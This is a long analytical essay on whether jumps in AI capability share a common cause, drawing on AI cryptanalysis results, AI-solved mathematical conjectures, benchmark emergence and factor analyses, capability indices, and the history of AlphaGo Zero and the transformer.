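Whether a break is evidence about AI in general depends on the kind of AI that made it. Saarinen distinguishes language models that reason about a cipher from neural networks that learn from samples of its output, such as the one Aron Gohr trained against the cipher Speck in 2019. Such a network is AI, but it is specialized, so its success on Speck is weak evidence about other ciphers and almost no evidence about AI in general.

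Evidence from a general model adds up quickly, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a sceptic thinks each serious attempt by Claude has a 5% chance of improving the best attack on a target, and an optimist thinks it has a 50% chance. One success is ten times as likely if the optimist is right. Four successes on unrelated targets are 10,000 times as likely, provided that luck on one doesn't affect the others. The percentages are invented, but the ratio grows quickly for any similar pair.

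Failures support the sceptic's view. Each is 1.9 times as likely on that view (95% against 50%), so 15 failures are enough to outweigh four successes. Companies have an obvious reason to publish only their best results. Anthropic described Claude's early failures on AES and its small gains on three other targets, but it didn't publish a list of everything it tried. Fixing the list of targets in advance and scoring every one would avoid this problem.

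### CryptanalysisBench

*CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) tests AI models on 191 schemes, most of them from four NIST competitions. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic. A model receives a scheme's source code and must write a program to attack it. A separate machine holds the secret key and responds only to the queries that the rules allow. The program must then succeed again against fresh secrets. If random guessing would win half the time, the program has to win at least 17 of 20 games, which would happen by luck about once in 800 tries.

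Tier 1 contains 49 schemes with known practical attacks. Tier 2 contains 142 schemes for which, with a few exceptions, the researchers found no published practical attack. Models tried most of these at full strength and in three weakened versions. The table gives the share of schemes that each model broke in at least one of two runs.

| Schemes | Claude Mythos 5 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GLM 5.2 |
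|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 85.7% | 75.5% | 75.5% | 73.5% | 65.3% |
| Tier 2, easy | 35.7% | 19.3% | 17.1% | 22.1% | 14.3% |
| Tier 2, medium | 23.6% | 11.4% | 8.6% | 13.6% | 9.3% |
| Tier 2, hard | 16.9% | 8.5% | 7.7% | 7.0% | 8.5% |
| Tier 2, full strength | 8.9% | 7.4% | 6.7% | 5.9% | 4.4% |

The last row makes the models' results look stronger than they were. The models broke 14 schemes at full strength, but ten of these had errors in the reference code and two had gaps in the written specification. Only two, SpoC and KINDI, had a flaw in the design itself. SpoC encrypts a message and protects it against tampering. If the message and its accompanying data are both empty, one version of SpoC skips a scrambling step at the start. By comparing the answer to an empty message with the answer to a one-block message, an attacker can work out the cipher's whole internal state and then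 run the cipher backwards to recover the key. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 found this attack separately, and Fluri and colleagues knew of no earlier report of it.

Two genuine design flaws in more than 130 schemes is a low rate, though the models worked with far less time and money than the $100,000 projects. Some of the schemes may also have no practical weakness.

Tier 1 raises a different doubt, because a model might remember a published attack. Fluri and colleagues checked for this with the Korean signature scheme AIMer. An efficient attack on its core was published in May 2026, after the models' training data ended. Four of the six models they tried recovered the secret under at least one set of rules, and none of them used the attack paper's main method. No model broke SIKE, although Castryck and Decru's attack had already been published. The models usually recognised the right weakness in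 a scheme but ran out of time turning it into a working program.

On 20 November the AI company MiniMax reported Tier 2 results from an internal model. The model broke the designs of the hash function Blender and the encryption scheme LOCKER, which the models tested in July had broken only through coding errors. For LOCKER, it shrank a table of equations from 42 petabytes to 58 megabytes and then recovered the shared secret in two seconds. It also produced the first practical collisions, meaning two messages with the same output, for the hash function Waterfall. MiniMax presented these results as examples, so they don't give a success rate, but they show that the ability isn't unique to Claude.

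Experiments with AI also led Saarinen to a new attack on some unusual versions of McEliece, an encryption scheme based on error-correcting codes. The attack solved a public challenge labelled 252 in about six minutes on a laptop. The highest-labelled challenge anyone had solved by the contest's deadline in May 2024 was 83. The labels measure only the work a crude brute-force search would need, so the difference is not a gain of 169 bits. Saarinen doesn't present the attack as a threat to the standardised version of McEliece.

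### Thirty-two famous problems in six months

Mathematics is a larger test of whether many jumps share one cause. By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT had resolved the unit distance conjecture, which is about points in the plane, and Claude had resolved the Jacobian conjecture, which is about polynomials. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, published in early December 2026 by the LessWrong author djbinder, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined, when the most resolved in a single year was four.

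Suppose that nothing had changed and that solutions arrive independently. At the record rate of four a year, one would expect two in six months. This is generous, because the long-run average was below one a year. The Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent events that arrive at a steady rate, gives the probability of 32 or more as

e^(−2) × (2^32/32! + 2^33/33! + …) ≈ 2.4 × 10^(−27).

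Ordinary luck doesn't explain a probability that small. djbinder may have chosen these six months because they were remarkable, but correcting for that multiplies the probability by less than a hundred, since there are only 68 half-years from 1992 through 2025.

A better objection is that several solutions may come from one discovery, as when a faster algorithm improves a whole group of equivalent problems. If every four solutions came from one discovery, there would be eight discoveries where one would expect an average of 0.5. The probability of at least that many is about 6 in 100 million, which is far larger than before but still tiny.

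The calculation rejects the combination of the old rate and independence, but it doesn't show which of the two failed. If the rates for all the problems had risen to a combined 64 solutions a year, 32 in six months would be normal, even if each arrived independently. But something would have had to raise the rate for many problems at once, and that would be a common factor in the sense used earlier. For a count of 32 to be even a one-in-twenty event, the rate would have to be about 12 times the old record.

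The calculation also doesn't identify the cause. A sudden influx of human mathematicians or a single powerful theorem could produce the same count. We can attribute the results to AI only because we know who or what solved the problems, as was also true of HAWK. The cause is probably best described as capable models combined with the money and attention that companies spent on running them. The same combination produced the algorithms that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

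The count also addresses most of the worry about unreported failures. A failed attempt on one of the 100 problems leaves it unresolved, so the count reflects the failure whether or not anyone announced it. But if the ranking included papers written in response to a solution, newly solved problems would rise in the list and inflate the total.

### Answers that a machine can check

All of these tasks have right and wrong answers, and a computer can often tell them apart. Automatic checking helps during training, because developers can reward a model for each correct result. Saarinen gives this as one reason models improved so much at mathematics and cryptography. Checking also helps during the search for a solution, because a model can test thousands of ideas and discard the failures. The common factor may therefore be skill at problems with checkable answers, and models could be much weaker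 at work where nobody can quickly tell whether a result is good.

The AES attack fits this explanation slightly less well, since nobody can run it and people needed weeks to confirm it, but Claude could still test the individual steps on a computer. Ducas told Leiden University that the last step of an attack is often easier because "you know where you want to go", and that the harder part is finding the right direction. People chose the targets in July, and for HAWK they had also done most of the work leading to the attack. A forecaster can reasonably expect more from Claude on other ciphers and open conjectures after its success on HAWK, but that success is much weaker evidence about whether Claude could pick a good research programme.

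Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the previous decade. These data don't support the narrower objection that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which are often easy to check once found.

### Uneven progress

Progress has also been patchy within mathematics. The rank of an elliptic curve measures how plentiful its solutions in fractions are, and nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record from at least 29 to at least 32, but they did not settle that question. *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reported that the searches used a technique Noam Elkies had pioneered in 2006.

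A common factor can improve some tasks much more than others. The July attacks ranged from a gain of about three bits on SHA-1 to the collapse of 13-round LEA, and 68 of djbinder's 100 problems stayed open through those six months. Someone judging the change from elliptic curves alone would have underestimated it, while LEA alone would have led them to overestimate it. A forecaster can therefore be fairly confident that general models will soon resolve additional famous problems but have little idea which ones.

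## Language-model benchmarks: abrupt tasks, smooth averages and a common factor

Ciphers and famous conjectures are a small and unusual set of tasks. Benchmarks, which are fixed collections of questions or jobs with a scoring rule, cover a wider range of tasks, and researchers have run dozens of them on hundreds of language models. The scores can help show whether performance on a single task jumps and whether performance on different tasks jumps at the same time.

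### Abilities that appear abruptly

Language models get steadily better at predicting text as developers train them with more computation, and this improvement can be forecast. Scores on many specific tasks don't follow the same pattern, as Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if small models lack it and large models have it, so extending the small models' scores would not have predicted it.

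One example is a test of short arithmetic problems, such as adding two three-digit numbers. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training computation, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10^22 operations. Google's LaMDA models did the same at about 10^23. On MMLU, a set of 57 tests in subjects such as law and history, models trained with about 10^22 operations did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 did much better.

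A model's failure on a test can be misleading. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on a test called Word in Context, and its developers suspected a flaw in the model's design. Google's PaLM, which had a similar design but used about eight times as much training computation, later beat chance.

### How scoring can create a jump

Many benchmarks give no credit for a partly correct answer. If a task has ten steps that each succeed independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability p^10.

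| Success on each step | Success on all ten |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 65% | 1.3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Raising p, the success rate on each step, from 0.8 to 0.95 lifts success on the whole task from 11% to 60%. The same 15-point gain from 0.5 to 0.65 lifts it only from 0.1% to 1.3%, a difference that would barely show on a test with a hundred questions. Steady progress on the steps therefore looks like long failure followed by sudden success on the task.

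Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most reported jumps come from how the tests are scored. When they counted how many digits GPT-3 models got wrong in an addition, instead of requiring every digit to be right, performance improved smoothly. They also generated many more test questions and found that even the smallest models beat chance under the strict rule. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One requires an exact match with the right answer, and the other gives full marks if the model rates the right option as most likely and zero otherwise.

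Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six BIG-Bench tasks, the probability models gave to the correct answer rose before their scores did. They considered this an incomplete explanation of the jumps in scores, because jumps also occur on multiple-choice questions, which don't require long answers. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice scoring also has a cut-off. When they scored LaMDA by the probability it gave to each option, its jumps on these questions disappeared too. Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists still thought the paper did not fully dispel the idea of emergence, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still describes the suddenness as contested.

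The dispute is partly about whether a score should measure usefulness or underlying ability. Someone who needs a correct sum or a working program gets little from an answer that is 90% right, so for that person the jump in usefulness is real. Schaeffer and colleagues' evidence concerns the underlying ability, which often improves gradually and so might be predictable.

Some forecasts of this kind have worked. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) fitted S-shaped curves to results on several supposedly emergent tasks, using only models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, and accurately predicted how stronger models would do. They used the same approach to predict, from the results of models weaker than GPT-3.5, how well GPT-4 would carry out multi-step tasks as an agent. The predictions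 relied on each model's scores on other benchmarks, so they worked only because different tasks have much in common.

### A model of many small skills

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed an explanation of how abrupt gains can add up to a smooth average. They assumed that a network's knowledge consists of separate skills, each of which it either has or lacks. Some skills are useful much more often than others, and the network learns the most useful ones first. If the frequency of the skills follows a power law, then after n skills the avoidable error that remains is proportional to

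n^(−α),

where α depends on how quickly the frequencies fall. With α = 0.4, doubling the number of skills removes about 24% of the remaining avoidable error, whether the network goes from 10 skills to 20 or from 1,000 to 2,000.

They tested the idea on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. In each, the network receives a string of 100 zeros and ones and must output whether three particular positions, which differ between subtasks, contain an odd number of ones. Under the frequency formula, the most common subtask supplied about 35% of the examples and the hundredth about one in 1,800. On each subtask, the network made no progress for a while and then improved quickly. These improvements came at different times, so the average error fell smoothly.

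Michaud and colleagues tested language models of different sizes on about 10 million tokens (words or parts of words) of real text. Prediction improved suddenly at one model size for some tokens but improved at several sizes for most, which suggests that predicting most tokens draws on many skills.

Later papers differ on how abrupt the learning is. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) extends the theory and suggests that networks learn skills gradually and in parallel. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) instead supports Michaud and colleagues. It links sudden gains to the moment a network learns an attention pattern, which determines the earlier words it uses to make a prediction. The timing is partly random, but larger models learn these patterns sooner on average. If that is right, forecasters may be able to predict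 how fast new abilities arrive without knowing which will come next.

In the artificial problem, the average improves smoothly even though the jumps on individual subtasks are not independent. The network learns the subtasks roughly in order of frequency, so the number learned so far nearly determines the results on all 500. The subtasks share a cause but improve at different times because they have different thresholds. A smooth average therefore does not prove that tasks improve independently.

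### How to extract a common factor

To look for a shared cause in real scores, researchers start with a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. They subtract each column's average and usually rescale the columns to the same spread. They then find the weighted sum of the columns that varies most across models, with the squared weights adding up to one. This sum is the first principal component. If it accounts for nearly all the variation in the table, one number per model is almost enough to reconstruct every score.

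The arithmetic is simple if every pair of N benchmarks has the same correlation r. The best weights are then equal, and the first component's share of the variation is

r + (1 − r)/N,

which is the bracket in the earlier formula for the variance of an average. With ten unrelated benchmarks the share is 10%, so even pure noise produces a first component of some size. With r = 0.73 it is 76%. Here, though, r compares scores across models, not changes over time.

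Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found a median correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, based on how each ranked the models. Ruan and colleagues analysed 77 models on eight benchmarks and found that one component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. A second component emphasised mathematics and code, and a third mostly reflected programming. The three together accounted for about 97% of the variation.

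Other studies have found a dominant factor of varying size. Ilić and Gignac (2024) found that a general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation across 591 models, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) puts the figure at 75%, based on 156 models and ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) puts it at 90%, but uses only five benchmarks for that estimate. The studies used different methods and data, so the spread from 66% to 90% is weak evidence about whether the factor is growing.

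Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which used only benchmarks created since 2023, gives the lowest estimate, with the first component capturing about half of the variation. The second component was barely larger than chance would produce, but it was interpretable. Models that scored high on it were good at operating computers and poor at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

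### Models and benchmarks on one scale

A table of scores has many gaps, because old models rarely take new tests and strong models get nearly full marks on old ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by giving each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D on the same scale. The expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where a describes how steeply the benchmark's scores rise. A model whose capability equals the difficulty gets 50%. If a is 2, a model one unit more capable gets 88%, and a model one unit less capable gets 12%. A computer then searches for the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores, in this case 1,324 of them from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared through others that overlap with both.

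The formula assumes that one number describes a model, which Ho and colleagues say is not strictly true. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it still explained 81% of the variation on average. Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. In its guide to the index, Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score even if it is very capable in its own field.

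The testing organisation METR combines tasks in another way, by estimating a time horizon for each model. As its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures to find the task length at which the model would succeed half the time. Ho and colleagues' capability score explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of this length. The median for single benchmarks was 62%, so the combined score contains information that most single benchmarks lack.

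### Similar tests and shared training

The high correlations might reflect the choice of tests, since a collection of near-copies of one test would produce a strong common factor but give no information about other abilities. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats its strong factor partly as a fault of current testing, because many benchmarks measure the same thing. Ho and colleagues think their collection leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and if they split one benchmark into two similar halves, it would count roughly twice in their fit.

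Near-copies among the benchmarks can't fully explain these correlations. Epoch AI sorted its benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other tasks, and the median correlation was only modestly higher within a category (0.79) than between categories (0.68). *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports one exception, a correlation of 0.04 between a coding test and a test of difficult general knowledge, but some of its correlations are based on as few as five models. All of these benchmarks consist of tasks that researchers can pose to a computer and score, so they don't show how performance would correlate with skill at work such as nursing or managing people.

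A more serious problem is that newer models are better at nearly everything, so any two tests that cover several years of models will rank them similarly. If general progress over the years accounts for three quarters of the variation on each of two tests, and the rest is independent, the correlation between them is 0.75. Yet a model that does unusually well for its date on one test is no more likely to do so on the other. The shared trend is a common factor, but it can't show whether a sudden gain on one task will appear on others.

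Shared training could also produce the correlation without any deep link between skills. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds in which benchmark scores would look much the same. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so raising it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, each skill takes separate work, but companies pay for all of them because customers want them all.

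In the deep world, a leap in coding is a sign that mathematics has improved too, whereas in the contingent world it mainly shows where a company put its money. Claude's profile is some evidence for the contingent world. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Claude models still did better in software engineering than their overall scores would suggest, though their weakness in mathematics may be shrinking. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 points overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software. Claude Fable 5.1 had 164 overall and 167 in software.

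These gaps are small next to the general rise. Three to five points is about three or four months of progress at the recent rate, and a new model is usually far better at its weaker skill than a model two years older is at its stronger one. Epoch AI suggested a better test, in which models try a benchmark unlike anything in their training to see whether the general factor still predicts the results. This is difficult for outsiders to set up because they don't know what the training data contained.

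Data from 2024 give more direct evidence that progress on different tasks can speed up together. Epoch AI found that growth in the best ECI score accelerated by 90% in April 2024, and growth in METR's time horizons by 40% in October. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI compared four measures of capability. On three of them, reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, brought both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as fast. The fourth, WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration. Several training methods changed in the same few months, so it is hard to say which of them caused the acceleration.

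### Looking for a jump in 2026

Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind the attacks on HAWK and AES, is an obvious model to check for another jump. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* argued that Anthropic had made far more general progress with it than two months would normally bring. Epoch AI combined about fifteen computer-security benchmarks and put the model around seven months ahead of trend. But *How good is Mythos?* pooled a different set of security tests and got a median estimate of 0.75 months ahead.

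Claude cut the work of attacking HAWK-256 by a factor of tens of millions, but even by the higher estimate, the security index moved by less than a year's progress. The index mostly measures how well models exploit software flaws, so it was unlikely to reflect an attack on a signature scheme.

The general index rose steadily for the first half of the year. On Epoch AI's list of record-setting reasoning models, scores rose from 137 for OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 to 162 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. A straight line rising about 14 points a year fits these records well, with no apparent break in the trend up to that point.

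Claude Fable 5.2 does show a jump in November. Globaia, a site that charts Epoch AI's data, gives it 174 points, while the straight line reaches about 168 by mid-November, so the model was roughly six points, or five months, ahead. The exact lead is uncertain because Epoch AI recalculates old scores whenever it adds data, and the 90% range for recent models extends about three points either way. One high score also can't show whether the trend has become steeper. Ho and colleagues tested their method for detecting acceleration on simulated data that contained none, and it wrongly detected acceleration 38% of the time on average.

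METR's time horizons can't settle the matter. METR (2026) explained in a February progress report that it had added longer tasks because most of the original ones took people eight hours or less. It still regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. Earlier in the year there was little sign of a jump. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found Claude Opus 4.6 slightly above the trend for tasks it completes half the time, and on the trend or slightly below it for tasks it completes 80% of the time.

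Five months is far too little to count as a discontinuity by the standard AI Impacts used for other technologies, which requires ten years for even a moderate one. But that standard is almost impossible for AI to meet, because the whole climb from LLaMA-7B, a small model from February 2023 with 96 points, to Fable 5.2 equals less than six years of progress at the recent rate. A lead of months can matter a good deal in a field that moves this fast.

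According to *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, the distances between ECI scores, like those between IQ scores, also come from modelling assumptions. A different but equally reasonable scale could make the leap to Fable 5.2 look larger or disappear.

### Many tasks crossing a threshold together

A steady rise in a common factor can still produce a sudden change in what AI can do. Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-author of Ho and colleagues' paper, had earlier made a similar argument about AI in general. He suggested that people can learn so many tasks so quickly because of a few underlying abilities, such as the ability to absorb their culture's knowledge, and that almost every task requires roughly human levels of these abilities to be done well. If so, as AI approaches those levels, even gradually, it should begin to beat people at many tasks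 within a short time.

The closer together the tasks' thresholds are, the shorter the period in which AI becomes superhuman at them. Suppose a general ability rises at a constant rate, and AI becomes superhuman at each of 100 tasks when that ability passes the task's threshold. The dates when this happens follow a bell curve centred on year 10. The table shows at how many tasks AI is superhuman by each year if the standard deviation of the dates is six months or five years.

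| Year | Spread of six months | Spread of five years |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 34 |
| 9 | 2 | 42 |
| 10 | 50 | 50 |
| 11 | 98 | 58 |
| 12 | 100 | 66 |

With the narrow spread, 96 tasks cross human level within two years, compared with 16 for the wide one, though the ability itself rises equally smoothly in both cases. Someone counting superhuman tasks would see a jump in the first case and gradual progress in the second, which is why Shah disliked this measure of progress. The count hardly moves until AI is already close to human level.

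Benchmarks are weak evidence of how widely real tasks vary in difficulty. Ho and colleagues found that their hardest tests were far beyond the best models of 2025, while models had mastered the easiest long ago. But researchers write new tests that current models fail, so the range of difficulty partly reflects what they wanted to measure. The tasks in ordinary jobs could span a narrower or wider range.

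The open problems of 2026 fit the idea of bunched thresholds fairly well. The 32 solutions came within six months, while the ECI rose by at most about a year's worth of progress. If the thresholds of many famous problems lay close together, a moderate rise in ability would be enough to solve many of them. However, companies also spent much more on attempting such problems, which could have produced a similar cluster even if the thresholds were widely spaced.

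Current models are uneven, which counts against the simplest version of Shah's argument, in which one or two abilities decide almost everything. Coey (2026) notes in *On Jaggedness* that every model so far makes basic mistakes on some tasks, while the best performance keeps rising. Coey treats a job as a chain of tasks and multiplies their success rates, as in the ten-step example above. A model that succeeds 99% of the time on each of five tasks and 30% of the time on a sixth completes the whole job only 29% of the time. If a person who succeeds 95% of the time takes over the sixth task, the figure rises to 90%.

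Weak spots of this kind may partly explain why models with high index scores can't yet do whole jobs. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The two models in the title had the highest ECI scores. If many jobs depend on the same missing ability, models could become able to do all of them at about the time they acquire it, even if scores on most of the benchmarks in the index barely change. Coey adds that by the time AI matches people on the tasks it does worst, its average performance will be far beyond theirs.

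## From AlphaGo Zero to reasoning models: insights that raised many tasks

Benchmark scores tend to rise together, but we can't tell from the scores alone whether one discovery could raise them all. People have argued about this since October 2017, when DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go without studying human games. After three days of playing against itself, it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

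AlphaGo Zero's neural network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each possible move, plus an estimate of who will win. Before each move, a search explores about 1,600 continuations, mostly of the moves that look best. Suppose the network gives moves A, B and C probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, but the search, which looks further ahead, explores 400, 1,100 and 100 continuations of them. Those are 25%, 69% and 6% of the total. Training moves the network's probabilities towards these shares and its estimate towards the game's result. A better network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats over millions of games.

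Within days, Eliezer Yudkowsky took this jump in one game as evidence about AI in general, in MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017). "Foom" means a runaway rise in an AI system's abilities. AlphaGo Zero had a simpler architecture (overall design) than earlier versions, ran on four specialised chips and used none of the Go knowledge people had built up over centuries. Go programs had also gone from posing no threat to professionals to far surpassing them in about two years, without any AI improving itself. Yudkowsky granted that AlphaGo was not a general AI, but argued that if a better architecture could do this much, human expertise was a weaker barrier to rapid gains in many fields than sceptics supposed.

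### The dispute about lumpiness

The main sceptic was Robin Hanson, who disagreed about lumpiness, the extent to which progress comes from a few large advances rather than many small ones. Hanson replied that computing already had many simple, general methods with superhuman results, such as sorting a list, and that AlphaGo Zero added one more. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, he said that most of the value in tools comes from specific ones and that intelligence is probably similar. Big ideas usually need many small ones to make them work, which smooths out their effect. Hanson accepted that AlphaGo was a lump, but no larger than others in 70 years of computing.

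Citations are Hanson's most measurable evidence. If a few insights drove most of the progress in a field, a few papers should collect an unusually large share of its citations. But when researchers divide each paper's citations by the average for its field and year, the distribution looks similar in most fields. It is roughly lognormal, with the top 1% of papers receiving about a tenth of all citations. Hanson expected progress in machine learning to be no lumpier than in other fields.

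Hanson acknowledged that citations might reflect a paper's rank within its field rather than the size of its contribution, though he thought this unlikely. If they did, the spread of citations would look the same in every field, even if some fields had far bigger breakthroughs than others.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, expected AI to change the world quickly but with clear warning. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argued that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to make, so somebody will make it first. In a 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky, he added that large gains from single ideas should become rarer as a field grows, and that within a few years even an idea that helped as much as a fourfold increase in computation would be very surprising.

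If Hanson is right, most ideas should bring small gains on particular tasks. If Yudkowsky is right, a simple change in architecture could raise performance on many tasks far above trend. If Christiano is right, an idea could also bring broad gains, but a weaker version of it should appear first, and the jumps in performance should shrink as investment grows.

### How far the Go method went

Within two months DeepMind had AlphaZero, which learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi with the same training procedure. Using thousands of chips, it overtook the chess program Stockfish after about four hours of training and the shogi program Elmo after about two. People had to supply only the rules of each game and a way to encode its boards and moves. In 2019, MuZero learned to predict the consequences of its moves without being given the rules, and also mastered Atari video games. In 2022, AlphaTensor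 treated the search for faster ways to multiply small matrices as a single-player game.

The method works best where a program can see the whole situation, try out moves with little computation and find out who won. Poker hides the opponent's cards, so DeepMind needed a different kind of search. For the strategy game StarCraft II, its researchers returned to training the program on human games before having it play against itself. Essays and conversations have no rule that determines a winner. Mathematics has something similar to one, because the proof checker Lean can verify whether a formal proof is correct. AlphaProof, which DeepMind announced in 2024, combined Lean with a language model and AlphaZero's method.

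This is more transfer than one would expect from a trick for Go, but less than Yudkowsky's argument requires. AlphaZero used the same method for every game but trained a separate network for each, so progress at chess did not improve its play at Go.

### The transformer

Researchers at Google published the transformer in June 2017, four months before AlphaGo Zero, as a design for machine translation. The main alternative was the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads one word at a time and keeps a running summary of fixed size. In a transformer, each word can draw directly on other words through a calculation called attention.

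For each word, the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It multiplies one word's query by another word's key, number by number, and adds up the results to score how relevant the second word is to the first. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to one and uses them to blend the values.

Take the sentence "The trophy didn't fit in the suitcase because it was too big." Suppose that "it" has a score of 2 with "trophy" and 0 with "suitcase", and ignore the other words. The weight on "trophy" is

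e² / (e² + e⁰) ≈ 0.88,

and the weight on "suitcase" is 0.12. The network's new description of "it" therefore contains mostly information about the trophy.

The numbers in this calculation don't have to stand for words. Program code is already text. Google's Vision Transformer of 2020 cut a 224-by-224-pixel picture into 196 small squares and treated each square like a word, with extra numbers to record its position. A transformer can also process all the pieces at once during training, which suits graphics chips, whereas an LSTM must finish one word before it starts the next.

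Moving to a new field sometimes required more data or specialized parts. The Vision Transformer did worse than established image networks when trained on about a million pictures, and overtook them only when trained on far more. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, also uses attention, but DeepMind added many parts designed specifically for proteins, so it looks more like Hanson's collection of specific tools than a language model does.

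A weaker version of the transformer came first, as Christiano would expect. Translation systems had combined attention with LSTMs since 2014, and the transformer kept the attention and dropped the LSTM. But Christiano estimated from the original translation results that the transformer needed about 100 times less computation for English to German and about ten times less for English to French, and he counted this large gain as evidence against his own view. The estimate is uncertain, because other ways of reading the same results give anything from no saving to a more than 300-fold saving.

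### Where the efficiency gains came from

A 2024 study led by Anson Ho estimated that better algorithms cut the computation needed to train a language model to a given standard by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which ideas were responsible.

Researchers took a small modern transformer, swapped individual components for older ones and measured how much more computation it then needed. Most improvements reduced computation by less than a factor of two. All the tested changes together, including the move from an LSTM, reduced it by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the separate savings would give 21.7. Improvements partly overlap, so combining the gains claimed in individual papers exaggerates progress.

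They then trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes. The transformer's advantage was about 8-fold at a modest standard of prediction and 29-fold at a stricter one, which takes more computation to reach. To see why it grows, suppose the avoidable error of an LSTM trained with C operations is a·C^(−p), and that of a transformer is b·C^(−q), with q larger than p. If the transformer can match the LSTM with only C/f operations, then

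b·(C/f)^(−q) = a·C^(−p), so f = (a/b)^(1/q) · C^(1 − p/q).

The saving f therefore increases with C. In Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation, the advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year while the computation used for notable models grows 4.1-fold. The advantage thus scales as computation to the power of about 0.35, so a thousand times more computation makes it about 11 times larger.

At the 2023 scale of about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, they break down the total saving as follows. The last column uses logarithms because savings multiply.

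| Change | Saving | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All other changes counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Together | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

The second change is the 2022 "Chinchilla" rule, under which developers increase training text in step with model size. Together, the two changes account for 88% of the total, which is much more concentrated than Hanson's view suggests.

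The 352-fold figure is a long extrapolation, because the largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers), compared with 175 billion in GPT-3. A small error in either exponent would change the result greatly. The two changes still made up most of the total when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the exponents by 25%. Their figures also fall short of the earlier 22,000-fold estimate by a factor of 6.5, and their experiments didn't test improvements in training data.

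*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) did test the effect of data. Patel and Han trained small models on combinations of public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 operations. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. This does not really conflict with the other study, because the transformer was already standard by 2019. The two results fit a history in which one large change came first and many smaller ones followed, though neither team worked at the scale of the leading companies.

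A sudden discovery can still look like smooth progress in yearly figures. In the extrapolation, the efficiency of a certain type of transformer improves by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at a constant two times that of an ordinary transformer. Much of the apparent yearly progress could therefore be one idea from 2017, the transformer, becoming more valuable as companies bought more chips.

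### Training on answers that a program can check

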